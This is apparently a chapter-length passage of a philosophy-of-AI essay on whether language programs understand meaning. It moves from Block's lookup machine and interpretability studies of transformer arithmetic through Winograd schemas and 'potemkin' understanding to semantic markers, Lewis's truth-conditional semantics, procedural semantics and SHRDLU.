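Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, also rejects Block's conclusion about the concept of intelligence, but agrees that the machine lacks it. He thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever the process behind it, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. One might develop the idea by asking the machine what has just fallen off the desk. It can't look, and its programmers wrote all its replies long before. Block's answer to this sort of case is that someone who has been on a desert island for 25 years can be intelligent without following the news, and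 that a table could in principle also cover everything a robot might see or hear. With that extension, it is hard to name any behaviour that would show the machine lacks intelligence. Block seems to have the stronger argument, though only for a machine even less feasible than the original.

### Multiplying and looking up the answer

Longuet-Higgins gave a much simpler example in the discussion after his lecture. If we ask a computer to multiply two numbers, he said, we can examine the computation to find out whether it multiplies them or looks up the answer. He thought we had to look at the process in this way before deciding whether a system had captured the meaning of what we typed.

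Take 47 × 36. One program has a table with the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 entries, and it finds 1,692. Another splits the numbers into tens and units and calculates

40 × 30 + 40 × 6 + 7 × 30 + 7 × 6 = 1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692.

If the programs are only asked about numbers below 100, their answers will never differ. For 147 × 36, the first program has no entry in its table, while the second gets 5,292 if it handles hundreds in the same way. A wider test reveals the difference between the programs, which is Sloman's point about evidence. But somebody could extend the table to three-digit numbers, and the testers would have to start again.

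Looking inside is a more efficient way to tell the programs apart, because changing a stored value produces different errors in each. Suppose we change the second program's stored value for 7 × 6 from 42 to 43. It will now answer 1,693 for 47 × 36, and it will also be off by one for 17 × 26 and 87 × 56, because all three calculations use that value. In the first program, changing the entry for 47 × 36 affects only that answer.

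The second program also looks things up, because it needs a table of one-digit products, just as a child does. So finding a lookup in a system doesn't show that the system merely looks up its answers. We need to know what it looks up and what it does with the result.

### Two networks that add

Researchers have answered this kind of question for real neural networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

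At first the network behaved like a lookup table, giving the right answers to the training sums and failing on the others. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the others right too. Researchers call this kind of late jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*. Beckmann and Queloz report that grokking was discovered because someone forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday, and that networks usually become simpler inside as it happens.

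Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network added. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. To combine two angles it uses a formula from school trigonometry. For numbers a and b, and a speed w at which the angle grows with the number,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum. At any one speed, two wrong candidates score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores from five speeds, so that a wrong candidate that does well at one speed still falls behind the right one, which scores 1 at all five.

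The team confirmed this by removing parts of the network's activity. It could no longer add without the parts that belonged to the five speeds, but it did slightly better without the rest. They also applied these measurements to earlier stages of training. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 or so passes through the training sums. Between then and about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually took shape, although the network still did badly on new sums. Its performance on new sums rose sharply only after that, as it cleared away the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, a test of its answers would have suggested pure memorising, even though a general method was already forming.

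Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some small networks that had learned modular addition used a different procedure, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. This is a small real-life example of Block's claim that different processes can produce the same behaviour. It doesn't support his harsher verdict that a lookup machine has no intelligence, because neither kind of network is a mere lookup table.

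In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and followed which features influenced which. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and features that respond to a 6 and a 9 indicate that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate and a last digit are enough to give 95.

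The researchers rightly call the last-digit features a lookup table. The table is for pairs of digits, and the model uses it far beyond textbook sums. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal started. When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated a different one, the answers changed as predicted. In Longuet-Higgins's terms, Haiku looks up the small parts and works out the whole, which is closer to the second multiplying program than to the first.

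When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described the method that children learn: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had done this. The model probably learned to add by predicting answers, and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. This doesn't show that Haiku fails to understand addition, since people are often wrong about how they do things too. But it does mean that asking a model about its method is just another behavioural test, and a poor one for finding out how it got its answer.

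The researchers say that their tracing gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in can also differ from the model, which is why the interventions matter. But for this one small sum, they could answer Longuet-Higgins's question.

### Tests of language models

Beckmann and Queloz observe that, if sceptics are right, language models are real-life approximations of Block's machine. The models are too small to be the machine itself. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems. They can't have looked up the proofs, because nobody had found them yet, but the proofs don't show which internal process produced them.

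But models do memorise some of their training text word for word, and they use shallow associations as well as more general methods. The practical worry is therefore Sloman's, that a model may do well on one test for reasons that won't carry over to the next. The history of a famous test of language understanding shows how this can happen.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test. A *Winograd schema*, named for an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the two sentences share almost all their words, the researchers expected that word statistics wouldn't help and that a program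 would have to know something about trophies and suitcases.

By 2019, language models with extra training on such problems were solving over 90% of them. Several things had gone wrong with the test, so few researchers concluded that the models had acquired common sense.

- Some items were easier than they looked. Trichelair and colleagues (2019) found that about one in seven could be solved by association. If a tree has crashed through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, the word "repaired" already goes better with "roof" than with "tree".
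- The usual scoring was too generous. A program that always picks the trophy gets half the answers right. Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave credit only if a model solved both sentences of a pair, which brings blind guessing down to 25%. They also removed the benefit of extra training on similar problems, and popular models of the time then did no better than chance.
- The sentences were on the internet, where language models get their training text. A model may simply have seen the answers.

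*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* examines Winogrande, a larger successor to the challenge. In one item, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". To see that "he" is Robert, a reader has to judge which event is more plausible. The thesis therefore tests models' plausibility judgments directly, by swapping words for more general or more specific ones. A model may rate a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as much less so. These experiments used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and systems built on it, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Newer models can still be tested the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

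Newer models give us more reason to ask whether a correct answer means what it would from a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can test people with just a few questions because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. For example, someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. If a model's misunderstandings follow other patterns, it could pass the exam and still lack the concept. The paper calls this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

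"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. The paper then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it, by sorting examples from non-examples, writing new examples, or editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

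The "potemkin rate" measures how often the models failed, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. The rate was 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for both writing and editing. A guesser gets half of the sorting examples wrong, so a rate of 0.55 means errors in about 27% of cases. In a second experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, had to judge which it was. The models often contradicted themselves here too, some much more than others. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, were almost perfectly consistent.

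This is good evidence that a correct definition is a poor test of whether a model can use a concept, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts. The study assumes that people who can define a concept can usually apply it, but it didn't test people on the same tasks. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story. Some of the failures may also have occurred because tokens don't show how words sound. A model may choose a bad rhyme even if it has the concept of rhyming.

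The study also examined only outputs. If a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, the two answers may not share a single internal state, or they may differ because the model had such a state but failed to use it the second time. To find out which, researchers would have to trace the model's internal computation as it works with rhyme schemes, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59.

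## Semantic markers: translating a sentence into a code that is never evaluated

ELIZA and Block's machine reply without any representation of what a sentence means. Around the time Weizenbaum was working on ELIZA, two philosophers at MIT, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, were asking what such a representation might look like. *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) proposed breaking word meanings into standard components called *semantic markers* and combining these by rule into a description of the whole sentence. Katz and the linguist Paul Postal developed the scheme further in a book the next year.

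Katz and Fodor meant their theory as an account of what speakers know, not as a design for a computer program. But they wanted rules that work only on the shapes of symbols, without help from a speaker's intuition, so a program could in principle apply them. Would that program understand the sentences it translated?

### From words to markers

People constantly understand sentences they have never heard before. Katz and Fodor conclude that speakers must know rules for working out the meaning of a new combination from the meanings of familiar words. Their theory therefore has a dictionary and a set of combining rules.

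The dictionary entry for "bachelor" has four senses. The first is (Human), (Male), [who has never married]. The second is also (Human) and (Male), but describes a young knight who serves under another knight. The third is (Human) and describes someone with a first degree. The fourth is (Animal) and (Male), and describes a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. The round brackets contain markers, which recur throughout the vocabulary. (Male), for example, also appears in the entries for "uncle" and "bull". The square brackets contain what is particular to the word. Katz often compared this kind of analysis to atomic theory and chemistry, as Begley documents.

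Katz and Fodor's main example is "The man hits the colorful ball". "Colorful" can mean brightly coloured or vivid, "ball" can mean a dance, a round object or a cannonball, and "hits" can mean "collides with" or "strikes". That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, but each sense restricts what it can combine with.

1. The vivid sense of "colorful" applies only to aesthetic objects and social activities, so it can go with the dance but not with the other two balls. The bright sense can go with all three. Four of the six combinations remain.
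2. Both senses of "hits" require a physical object as the thing hit. This excludes the two combinations that involve a dance, and leaves two.
3. Each of these goes with either sense of "hits", so the sentence has four *readings*.

In one of the readings, the parts of the sentence look like this:

- "the man": a particular (Physical Object), which is (Human), (Adult) and (Male)
- "hits": an (Action) with (Instancy) and (Intensity), here [striking]
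- "the colorful ball": a particular (Physical Object) with (Color), here [bright and varied] and [round]

(Instancy) means that the event has no duration, and (Intensity) that one can do it hard or gently.

The theory can then predict what speakers notice about a sentence. A sentence with several readings is ambiguous. "The bill is large" may be about a debt or a beak, but adding "but need not be paid" leaves only the debt. A sentence with no reading, like "The paint is silent", is anomalous. Two sentences that share a reading are paraphrases, at least on that reading. "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" count as paraphrases because the theory gives the passive sentence the reading of the active one.

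The theory goes far beyond ELIZA. It gives "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" different readings, and its method applies to sentences nobody prepared it for.

### How far bare numbers can go

A theory can make some of these predictions just by assigning numbers to senses. In *Common Sense in Semantics*, Katz (1982) describes a first version of his theory that does this. "Creature with a heart" gets the number 17 and "creature with a kidney" gets 27, so the theory correctly treats the two phrases as different in meaning, even though they apply to the same animals. Synonyms get the same number, an ambiguous phrase gets several, and a meaningless one gets none.

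Katz counts this as a success but not a complete theory, because a number has no parts. He wants to explain why "The police chased the demonstrators" entails "The police followed the demonstrators". In his later notation, the markers for a word form a tree. The tree for "follow" describes a physical activity, a movement towards wherever somebody is. The tree for "chase" adds that the movement is fast and that its purpose is to catch them. The first sentence entails the second because the tree for "chase" includes the whole tree for "follow".

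The number 17 would work just as well as Katz's semantic markers for "creature with a liver". This seems to be a problem for Katz, because it suggests that a theory can be right about which phrases are synonymous or ambiguous without containing anything about what they mean.

Markers are harder to dismiss because they also predict entailments correctly. But if somebody swapped (Male) and (Female) everywhere in the dictionary and the rules, every prediction would stay the same, because the rules respond only to the shapes of the symbols. We don't notice this when we read a translation into markers because the labels look like English words we understand. Katz and Fodor themselves insist that (Human) is a theoretical construct and not the English word.

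### Lewis's objection

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *General Semantics* (1970), he calls the code "Semantic Markerese" and treats it as one more language, so assigning markers to an English sentence means translating it into Markerese. Lewis objects that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Someone can know the Markerese translation without knowing when the English sentence would be true, which is the first thing one would expect an account of its meaning to provide.

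He adds that Latin might serve just as well. A person who knows neither English nor Latin can learn from a list that "Some cat is asleep" corresponds to "Aliqua feles dormit" without learning what either sentence means. Lewis grants that Markerese might be tidier than Latin. It could be free of ambiguity, for example, which would make its truth conditions easier to state, but somebody would still have to state them.

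Lewis asks what a meaning does and then looks for something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true, given how things are, who is speaking, when, where and so on. Something that determines one thing from others is a function. So at least part of a sentence's meaning is a function that takes these circumstances and returns true or false.

### Two cats and a dog

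Take a situation with two cats, Tom and Felix, and a dog, Rex. Felix and Rex are asleep.

- things = {Tom, Felix, Rex}
- cats = {Tom, Felix}
- asleep = {Felix, Rex}

With some made-up dictionary entries in Katz and Fodor's style, the translations into markers might be:

- "Some cat is asleep": `[at least one] (Physical Object) (Animal) [feline] (State) [sleeping]`
- "Every cat is asleep": `[without exception] (Physical Object) (Animal) [feline] (State) [sleeping]`

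In logical notation, the same sentences are:

- ∃x (CAT(x) ∧ ASLEEP(x)): there is at least one thing x such that x is a cat and x is asleep.
- ∀x (CAT(x) → ASLEEP(x)): for every thing x, if x is a cat, then x is asleep.

We evaluate the formulas for one thing at a time. CAT(x) is true if x is on the list of cats, and ASLEEP(x) is true if x is on the list of sleepers. An "and" formula is true if both parts are true. An "if" formula is false only if the first part is true and the second is false.

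| x | CAT(x) | ASLEEP(x) | CAT(x) ∧ ASLEEP(x) | CAT(x) → ASLEEP(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | true | false | false | false |
| Felix | true | true | true | true |
| Rex | false | true | false | true |

The ∃ formula is true if at least one entry in its column is "true". Felix's entry is "true", so "Some cat is asleep" is true. The ∀ formula is true only if every entry in its column is "true". Tom's entry is "false", so "Every cat is asleep" is false. Rex doesn't affect either result, which is correct because neither sentence is about dogs.

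When Tom falls asleep, the list of sleepers becomes {Tom, Felix, Rex}, and Tom's row has "true" in every column. "Some cat is asleep" is still true, and "Every cat is asleep" changes from false to true, but the translation of each sentence into markers stays the same.

But so are both formulas. Pitt makes this point against Lewis in *On Markerese*, which defends and repairs Katz's notation. Representations in any formal system need interpreting, he says, including those of standard logic. Their purpose is to make explicit the structure of what they represent.

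Pitt is right about the notation. ∀ and → are just marks on paper, and the rules did all the work in the table. Somebody could write similar rules for markers, so that `[at least one]` would mean a search through the list of things. Lewis's objection is therefore to a theory that stops once it has a translation, whatever the translation looks like. (Translating the markers into yet another code would only postpone the problem.)

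Pitt would say that Katz had no reason to go on. In Katz's later work, the sense of an expression doesn't determine what it refers to, and a theory of sense only has to explain things like synonymy and redundancy. Pitt thinks Lewis's demand for truth conditions only states a preference. Perhaps it does, if the dispute is about which subject deserves the name "semantics". But our question is whether a program understands "Every cat is asleep". If the program has only the markers, nothing in it reflects the fact that Tom's falling asleep matters to this sentence and not to the other one, so it seems to be missing what the sentence says.

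Katz's better argument is that truth conditions can't be the same thing as meaning. "One plus one is two" and "There are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible situation, so they have the same truth conditions, but they differ in meaning. Lewis agrees that it would be absurd to give all tautologies the same meaning, and his full account also includes how a sentence is built up, with a function for each part. Meaning therefore involves more than truth conditions, but it doesn't follow that a representation of a sentence's meaning can leave them out.

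### Three demands that "evaluable" can express

When someone says that a representation has to be evaluable, they may be asking for any of these:

- *Truth conditions.* There is a fact about which situations would make the representation true, whether or not anyone can find out if they obtain.
- *Calculation.* The system itself can work out the value, at least if it has the relevant information.
- *Use.* The value makes a difference to what the system does.

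A program that runs the lights in a cattery might have the formula for "Every cat is asleep" in its memory. If the program does nothing with the formula, the formula has truth conditions only because we have a rule for reading it. If an engineer adds a routine that checks the formula against a list of sleeping cats every minute and writes "true" or "false" to a file that nothing reads, the program calculates the formula's truth value. If the program also dims the lights whenever the value is "true", it uses the value.

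Lewis's argument supports only the demand for truth conditions. He deliberately separates the description of a language as an abstract system from the facts about people that make it the language they use, and he thinks mixing the two only causes confusion. His functions also don't have to follow any simple rule, so some may be impossible for any computer to compute. Stopping at truth conditions seems right for a theory of meaning. "An even number of cats were asleep in Britain at midnight" has a truth condition, and we understand it, although nobody could work out whether it is true.

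It would therefore be unreasonable to ask a machine to calculate the value of every sentence it understands. It is more plausible to ask this only in easy cases. Suppose someone can see Tom, Felix and Rex, and knows which of them are cats and which are asleep, but has no idea whether "Every cat is asleep" is true. It is hard to believe that this person knows what the sentence says. If understanding a sentence involves knowing its truth condition, someone who understands it should be able to tell whether it is true in a case this easy. But this relies on a claim about what it takes to know something, which Lewis's argument doesn't provide.

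The demand that a system use its information has another source. Probes show that some networks contain information that has no effect on their answers. The cattery program likewise has the right value in a file it never reads, so we couldn't explain anything it does by saying that it registers whether the cats are asleep.

### Questions and commands

Truth conditions only fit statements. "Is every cat asleep?" isn't true or false, and neither is "Wake every cat!" Lewis considers two ways to deal with this.

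One way to handle statements, questions and commands is to divide each sentence into a *sentence radical*, which describes a state of affairs, and a *mood*. "You are late", "Are you late?" and "Be late!" all have the radical "that you are late". The mood determines what people are supposed to do with the radical. Speakers should utter a statement only if its radical is true, and someone given a command by a person with authority over them should make its radical true. As Lewis points out, this works well for yes-or-no questions but not for "Who is Sylvia?", which doesn't ask about a complete state of affairs.

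Lewis prefers to treat "Be late!" as a paraphrase of "I command you to be late", and "Who is Sylvia?" as a paraphrase of "I ask who Sylvia is", so even commands and questions have truth values. "Be late!" is then true whenever someone seriously says it, because that person does command it, even if you turn up on time. Lewis is happy with this result, and it may be fine for a general theory of language. But it doesn't help us find out whether a machine has understood a command, because the truth value is the same whether or not the machine obeys.

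For that purpose, more useful values are answers for questions and "obeyed" or "not obeyed" for commands. Lewis's functions can return things of any kind, so they can return these. In the original situation, "Is every cat asleep?" has the value "no", and "Which cats are asleep?" has the value {Felix}. After Tom falls asleep, the values are "yes" and {Tom, Felix}.

"Wake every cat!" is obeyed if neither Tom nor Felix is on the list of sleepers afterwards. If Felix is still asleep, the machine may have understood the command but failed to carry it out. Unlike a statement, a command that doesn't fit the situation is unfulfilled rather than wrong.

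### Lepore: a list of sleepers is not sleep

In the 1980s, the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that the charge against Katz also applies to much of the semantics that was supposed to replace markers. In the table, ASLEEP(Felix) is true if Felix is on the list for ASLEEP. Someone can know this, and know the formula's value for every possible list, without knowing that ASLEEP has anything to do with sleeping. Renaming ASLEEP to Q would leave all the values the same. So someone may know when a sentence is true relative to a set of lists and still not know when it is true.

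Lewis has a partial defence. His functions take whole possible worlds as input rather than lists, and in a possible world animals are really asleep or awake. But a computer can store only a list, so the problem of grounding remains.

Lepore's argument doesn't justify the markers. It requires truth without qualification, which is more than evaluation against lists, and it makes the cattery program look less impressive. But the cattery program still has one advantage over a program that only translates sentences into markers. If something keeps its list of sleeping cats up to date, the values it computes will change as cats fall asleep and wake up. Nothing changes in the translating program when a cat falls asleep, however good its information is.

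### Meaning as inference

Some philosophers think a theory of meaning should not start from truth. According to *inferential-role* theories, a sentence's meaning depends on the inferences one can make to it and from it. On this view, understanding "Every cat is asleep" means being ready to conclude that Tom is asleep if one learns that he is a cat, and to give up the sentence if one then learns that he is awake.

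This works extremely well for words like "and" and "every". It also explains how people can understand talk about electrons or the French Revolution, which they have never encountered. It appeals to people who study machines because inferences are steps inside the system, where researchers can look for them.

It even provides a defence of the markers. If meaning is a matter of inference, then a code that lets us infer "followed" from "chased" captures some of it. Katz would reject this defence, because he thinks which inferences people draw is a question for psychology. If English speakers turn out to infer "Henry is stuffy" directly from "Henry is English", the theory would have to count stuffiness as part of what "English" means. Katz borrows from Frege, who imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. A psychologist can only report that they think differently from us, but we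 also want to know who is right.

An inferential-role theorist can reply that meaning depends on the inferences people *ought* to draw, not the ones they happen to draw. This reply seems right, but it brings back a standard of correctness. In the original situation, it would be a mistake to infer "Every cat is asleep" from "Felix is asleep". The usual explanation is that the premise is true and the conclusion false, because Tom is awake. Some inferentialists instead take correct inference as basic and use it to explain truth. Either way, on this view, a representation has a role that the system can get right or wrong.

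In small situations, the two approaches nearly coincide. If we treat the lists as premises, including "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is asleep", then "Some cat is asleep" follows. After Tom falls asleep, "Every cat is asleep" follows too, provided we add the premise that Tom and Felix are the only cats. (This premise was implicit in the table, which had no row for any other cat.) A program that reasons correctly from an up-to-date list of facts does much the same as one that evaluates formulas against it. So this theory keeps a form of evaluation but replaces truth with correct inference.

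### Chomsky and Pietroski: people refer, words don't

The linguist Noam Chomsky has more radical doubts, and Pietroski, in *The Character of Natural Language Semantics*, develops them, using several of Chomsky's examples, into an argument that the meaning of a sentence doesn't determine its truth condition. "Unicycles have wheels" seems true, although no unicycle has wheels, and "Jim's unicycle has wheels" is false. "Beavers build dams" is true, but "Dams are built by beavers" suggests that beavers build the typical dam, which is false. This also looks awkward for Katz and Fodor, who wanted to give a passive sentence the same reading as its active counterpart. It is hard to see what regular rules could derive the right truth conditions from the meanings of the words in all these cases.

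Pietroski concludes that truth conditions result from an interaction among the sentence's meaning, the speaker's other beliefs, the circumstances, and what reasonable people would use the sentence to say. Meanings limit what a speaker can refer to with a word, but "People refer to things, words don't." He is willing to let linguists assign each sentence one of two values, and to let the values of the parts determine the value of the whole. But they could just as well call these values "on" and "off". Identifying them with truth and falsity is a further claim, which he thinks the evidence doesn't support.

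The beavers alone don't settle the matter, because general statements of this kind are notoriously difficult, and Pietroski admits that clever theorists may be able to explain any particular example. But even "Every cat is asleep" depends on circumstances. Someone who says it at home in the evening isn't talking about all the cats in the world. Longworth notes that this dependence on context has led many people to doubt that truth conditions can give the fixed meaning of a sentence. Lewis tries to accommodate it by making the time, place, speaker and previous conversation inputs to his functions, but Pietroski thinks that some of what matters is too unruly for that.

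Even if Pietroski is right, a person who says "Every cat is asleep" at home in the evening has made a claim, and it is false if Tom is awake. Pietroski's argument moves the truth condition from the sentence to the claim that somebody makes with it on a particular occasion, and the claim is what matters for a machine that has to deal with a message. But we shouldn't expect to find a state whose truth condition depends on words and grammar alone, since it may also have to depend on whose cats are under discussion. A system with nothing but "on" and "off" values for sentences would be little better than one with markers. Pietroski doesn't think speakers are limited in this way, because on his account they can also use the rest of their minds.

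## Programs that work out the answer: the party guests and the toy blocks

Longuet-Higgins also criticized ELIZA in the Gifford lecture of the early 1970s where he told the story of the salesman. He admired its grammar and its conversational strategy, but he thought it should have treated sentences as pieces of program to run, not "merely as objects to be manipulated". A program that translates sentences into semantic markers has the same fault, because it manipulates the sentence much more thoroughly but still doesn't run it.

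### Sentences as instructions

His first example is how a listener works out what to write down on hearing "three hundred and nineteen". "Three" brings up the digit 3. "Hundred" puts two noughts after it, which makes 300, and "nineteen" replaces the noughts with 19. Each word sets off a step, and together the steps produce 319.

Longuet-Higgins and his colleague Stephen Isard proposed treating English sentences in general this way. On their view, the meaning of an utterance is the computation it specifies, which is the mental steps the speaker intends it to set off in the hearer. Theories of this type are called *procedural semantics*. Grammar determines what the steps are and how they fit together, as it does in a programming language. "Please shut the door and open the window" joins two instructions, so the hearer should carry out both.

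Commands fit this view most easily, and questions fit fairly well. If you ask me the time and I say "half past five", I have carried out an instruction to find something out and report it. If I refused, your request would still keep its meaning, just as a program keeps its meaning when a power cut stops it from running. Longuet-Higgins admits that statements are subtler. They may produce no visible response, only a change in the hearer's state of mind. He thinks they arise most naturally as answers to questions, including questions nobody has asked aloud.

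The theory also explains how an intelligible sentence can fail. Longuet-Higgins imagines suddenly turning to the Principal in the lecture room and saying "Follow that taxi!" The Principal knows all the words but can't carry out the instruction, because there is no taxi. He will either ask "What taxi?" or lead the speaker gently out of the room. Longuet-Higgins says a good model of conversation should also be able to identify this sort of problem.

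### The party program

The program he described in the lecture can do it for one small subject, the arrival of guests at a party. Its stored facts include the order in which the guests come and the fact that a man called Cuthbert isn't invited and won't come. It also has a setting for the present moment, which its makers can move. If we number the arrivals, the facts look something like this:

- arrivals: Al 1, Bert 2, Bob 3, Charlie 4, David 5, Derek 6, Ed 7, Fred 8, and so on up to Harry, say at 10
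- never arrives: Cuthbert
- now: 0 (the party hasn't started)

(Longuet-Higgins lists Bob before Bert but says that the guests arrive in alphabetical order. It makes no difference here.)

The program first picks out the tense, the subject and any time phrases, and fills gaps from the conversation so far. It then turns the question into logical operations on the stored facts. Longuet-Higgins gives only this outline, but for "Will Fred arrive before Harry?" the operations could be:

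1. Look up both arrivals, which gives 8 for Fred and 10 for Harry.
2. "Will" places both in the future, so check that both numbers are greater than the number for now. They are.
3. "Before" requires the first to be smaller than the second. It is, so reply "Yes".

When the user then asks only "Just before?", the program fills in the rest from the previous question and answers "No", because somebody else comes in between.

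Now the makers move the present moment to just after Charlie's arrival, so now = 4, and the user asks, "Will Bob arrive before Bert?" This time the second step fails, because both men are already there. Either "yes" or "no" would suggest that they were still on their way. The program replies, "Bert already has." (This corrects the mistake without revealing which of the two came first, which may be what the user wanted to know.)

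Before the party, the same question would have had a straightforward answer. The reply changes only because the time has changed. Unlike ELIZA and the marker theory, the program therefore has a representation of the question whose value depends on the situation, and it uses that value to reply. It also treats a question without a proper value as a separate case.

The program can't do much else. Longuet-Higgins says it parses questions "in a primitive way", and at the time of the lecture he and his colleagues were still struggling with words like "may" and "must". Holmes, in *Saying when*, has since put a program online that answers questions about nearly the same party, so readers can try the idea.

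### A command in the blocks world

Longuet-Higgins talked about his own group's work and left out the details of SHRDLU, a far more ambitious program, because its author, Terry Winograd of MIT, was about to lecture on it in the same room. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes how the user types to a simulated robot with one arm and a table of toy blocks, pyramids and a box, all shown on a television screen. The program stores the scene as a list of facts such as `(IS B1 BLOCK)`, `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)`, which mean that the object B1 is a block, that it is red, and that B2 rests on it.

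The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", from Winograd's sample dialogue, is ambiguous. The user may want the pyramid put on a block that is in the box, or may want a pyramid that is already on a block put into the box. SHRDLU deals with the ambiguity roughly as follows.

*Parse.* The grammar program works from left to right and first tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object.

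*Procedure.* SHRDLU doesn't wait for the end of the sentence to find out whether this makes sense. It turns the description into a small search program, which in Winograd's notation would look something like this:

```
(GOAL (IS ?X1 PYRAMID))
(GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X1 BLUE))
(GOAL (IS ?X2 BLOCK))
(GOAL (SUPPORT ?X2 ?X1))
```

?X1 and ?X2 are placeholders for object names. The program goes through the lines in order, looking for objects that make each one true. When a line fails, it returns to its last choice and tries another object. No blue pyramid is standing on a block in the scene at that point, so the search runs out of candidates.

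In the second parse, the grammar program tries the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid", and the search finds the pyramid. The program reads the remaining words, "on the block in the box", as the place to put it, and another search finds the block.

*Action.* The command has become a goal, to put one particular object on top of another. The procedure for this goal calls other procedures. If the hand is holding something else, for example, one procedure finds a free spot on the table to put that object down, and another works out where the hand must move. When everything is done, the program prints OK.

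If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block outside the box, the first search would have succeeded, and SHRDLU would have moved the pyramid into the box instead. So changing one stored fact can change how the program interprets the same ten words.

The program also records which goal led to which. When the user asks why it picked up a pyramid, it replies, "TO GET RID OF IT." The user keeps asking why, and each reply moves up one goal, until the fifth reply is "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO." SHRDLU's explanations come from the record of what it did, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing a method it hadn't used.

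SHRDLU accepts some statements and checks others against its records. The user tells it that they own blocks that aren't red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. The program has no information of its own about ownership, so it stores the statement. When the user then asks whether they own the box, it answers no, because the box contains a pyramid and therefore supports one. But when the user claims that there were five blocks to the left of the box at an earlier moment, the program checks its records and replies, "NO, ONLY FOUR OF THEM".

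SHRDLU even contains semantic markers. Asked whether the table can pick up blocks, it answers no, because "pick up" requires an animate subject and the table is marked INANIMATE. Winograd calls the markers "a useful but rough approximation" to human reasoning and uses them to rule out nonsensical readings quickly. This seems a better use of markers than treating them as the meaning of the sentence.

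SHRDLU's vocabulary is small, but the user can extend it. Once the user defines the new word "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program can look for steeples and build one. But Winograd recalled in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the famous dialogue very carefully, line by line. A question outside the dialogue might get an answer if it was close enough to one in it.

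Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, praises the program but doubts that its method would work outside the blocks world. He found only one clearly ambiguous word in the system, "contain", which means one thing for a box and another for a stack. The definition of "pick up" is a recipe for picking up a block, which would not help the program understand "I picked up my bags from the platform, and ran for the train". Wilks therefore thinks the definition gives one use of the phrase and not its sense.

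Winograd has a partial answer to this. Each definition in SHRDLU is a program that can take the rest of the sentence into account, so "Pick up all of your toys" would make the robot put everything in the box. But somebody has to write each of these uses by hand, and ordinary conversation would require an enormous number of them. Winograd illustrates the problem with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is the table, because nothing in a tool box will mend a bottle; if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, "it" is the bottle. A listener has to work out what the speaker intends, and Winograd says that SHRDLU makes "only the most primitive use" of such reasoning.

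### "Fail to carry out this command"

Longuet-Higgins had a logical reason for preferring instructions to truth conditions. "This statement is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true. Sentences like this cause trouble for a theory that explains meaning by truth, and he hoped to avoid that trouble by starting from commands.

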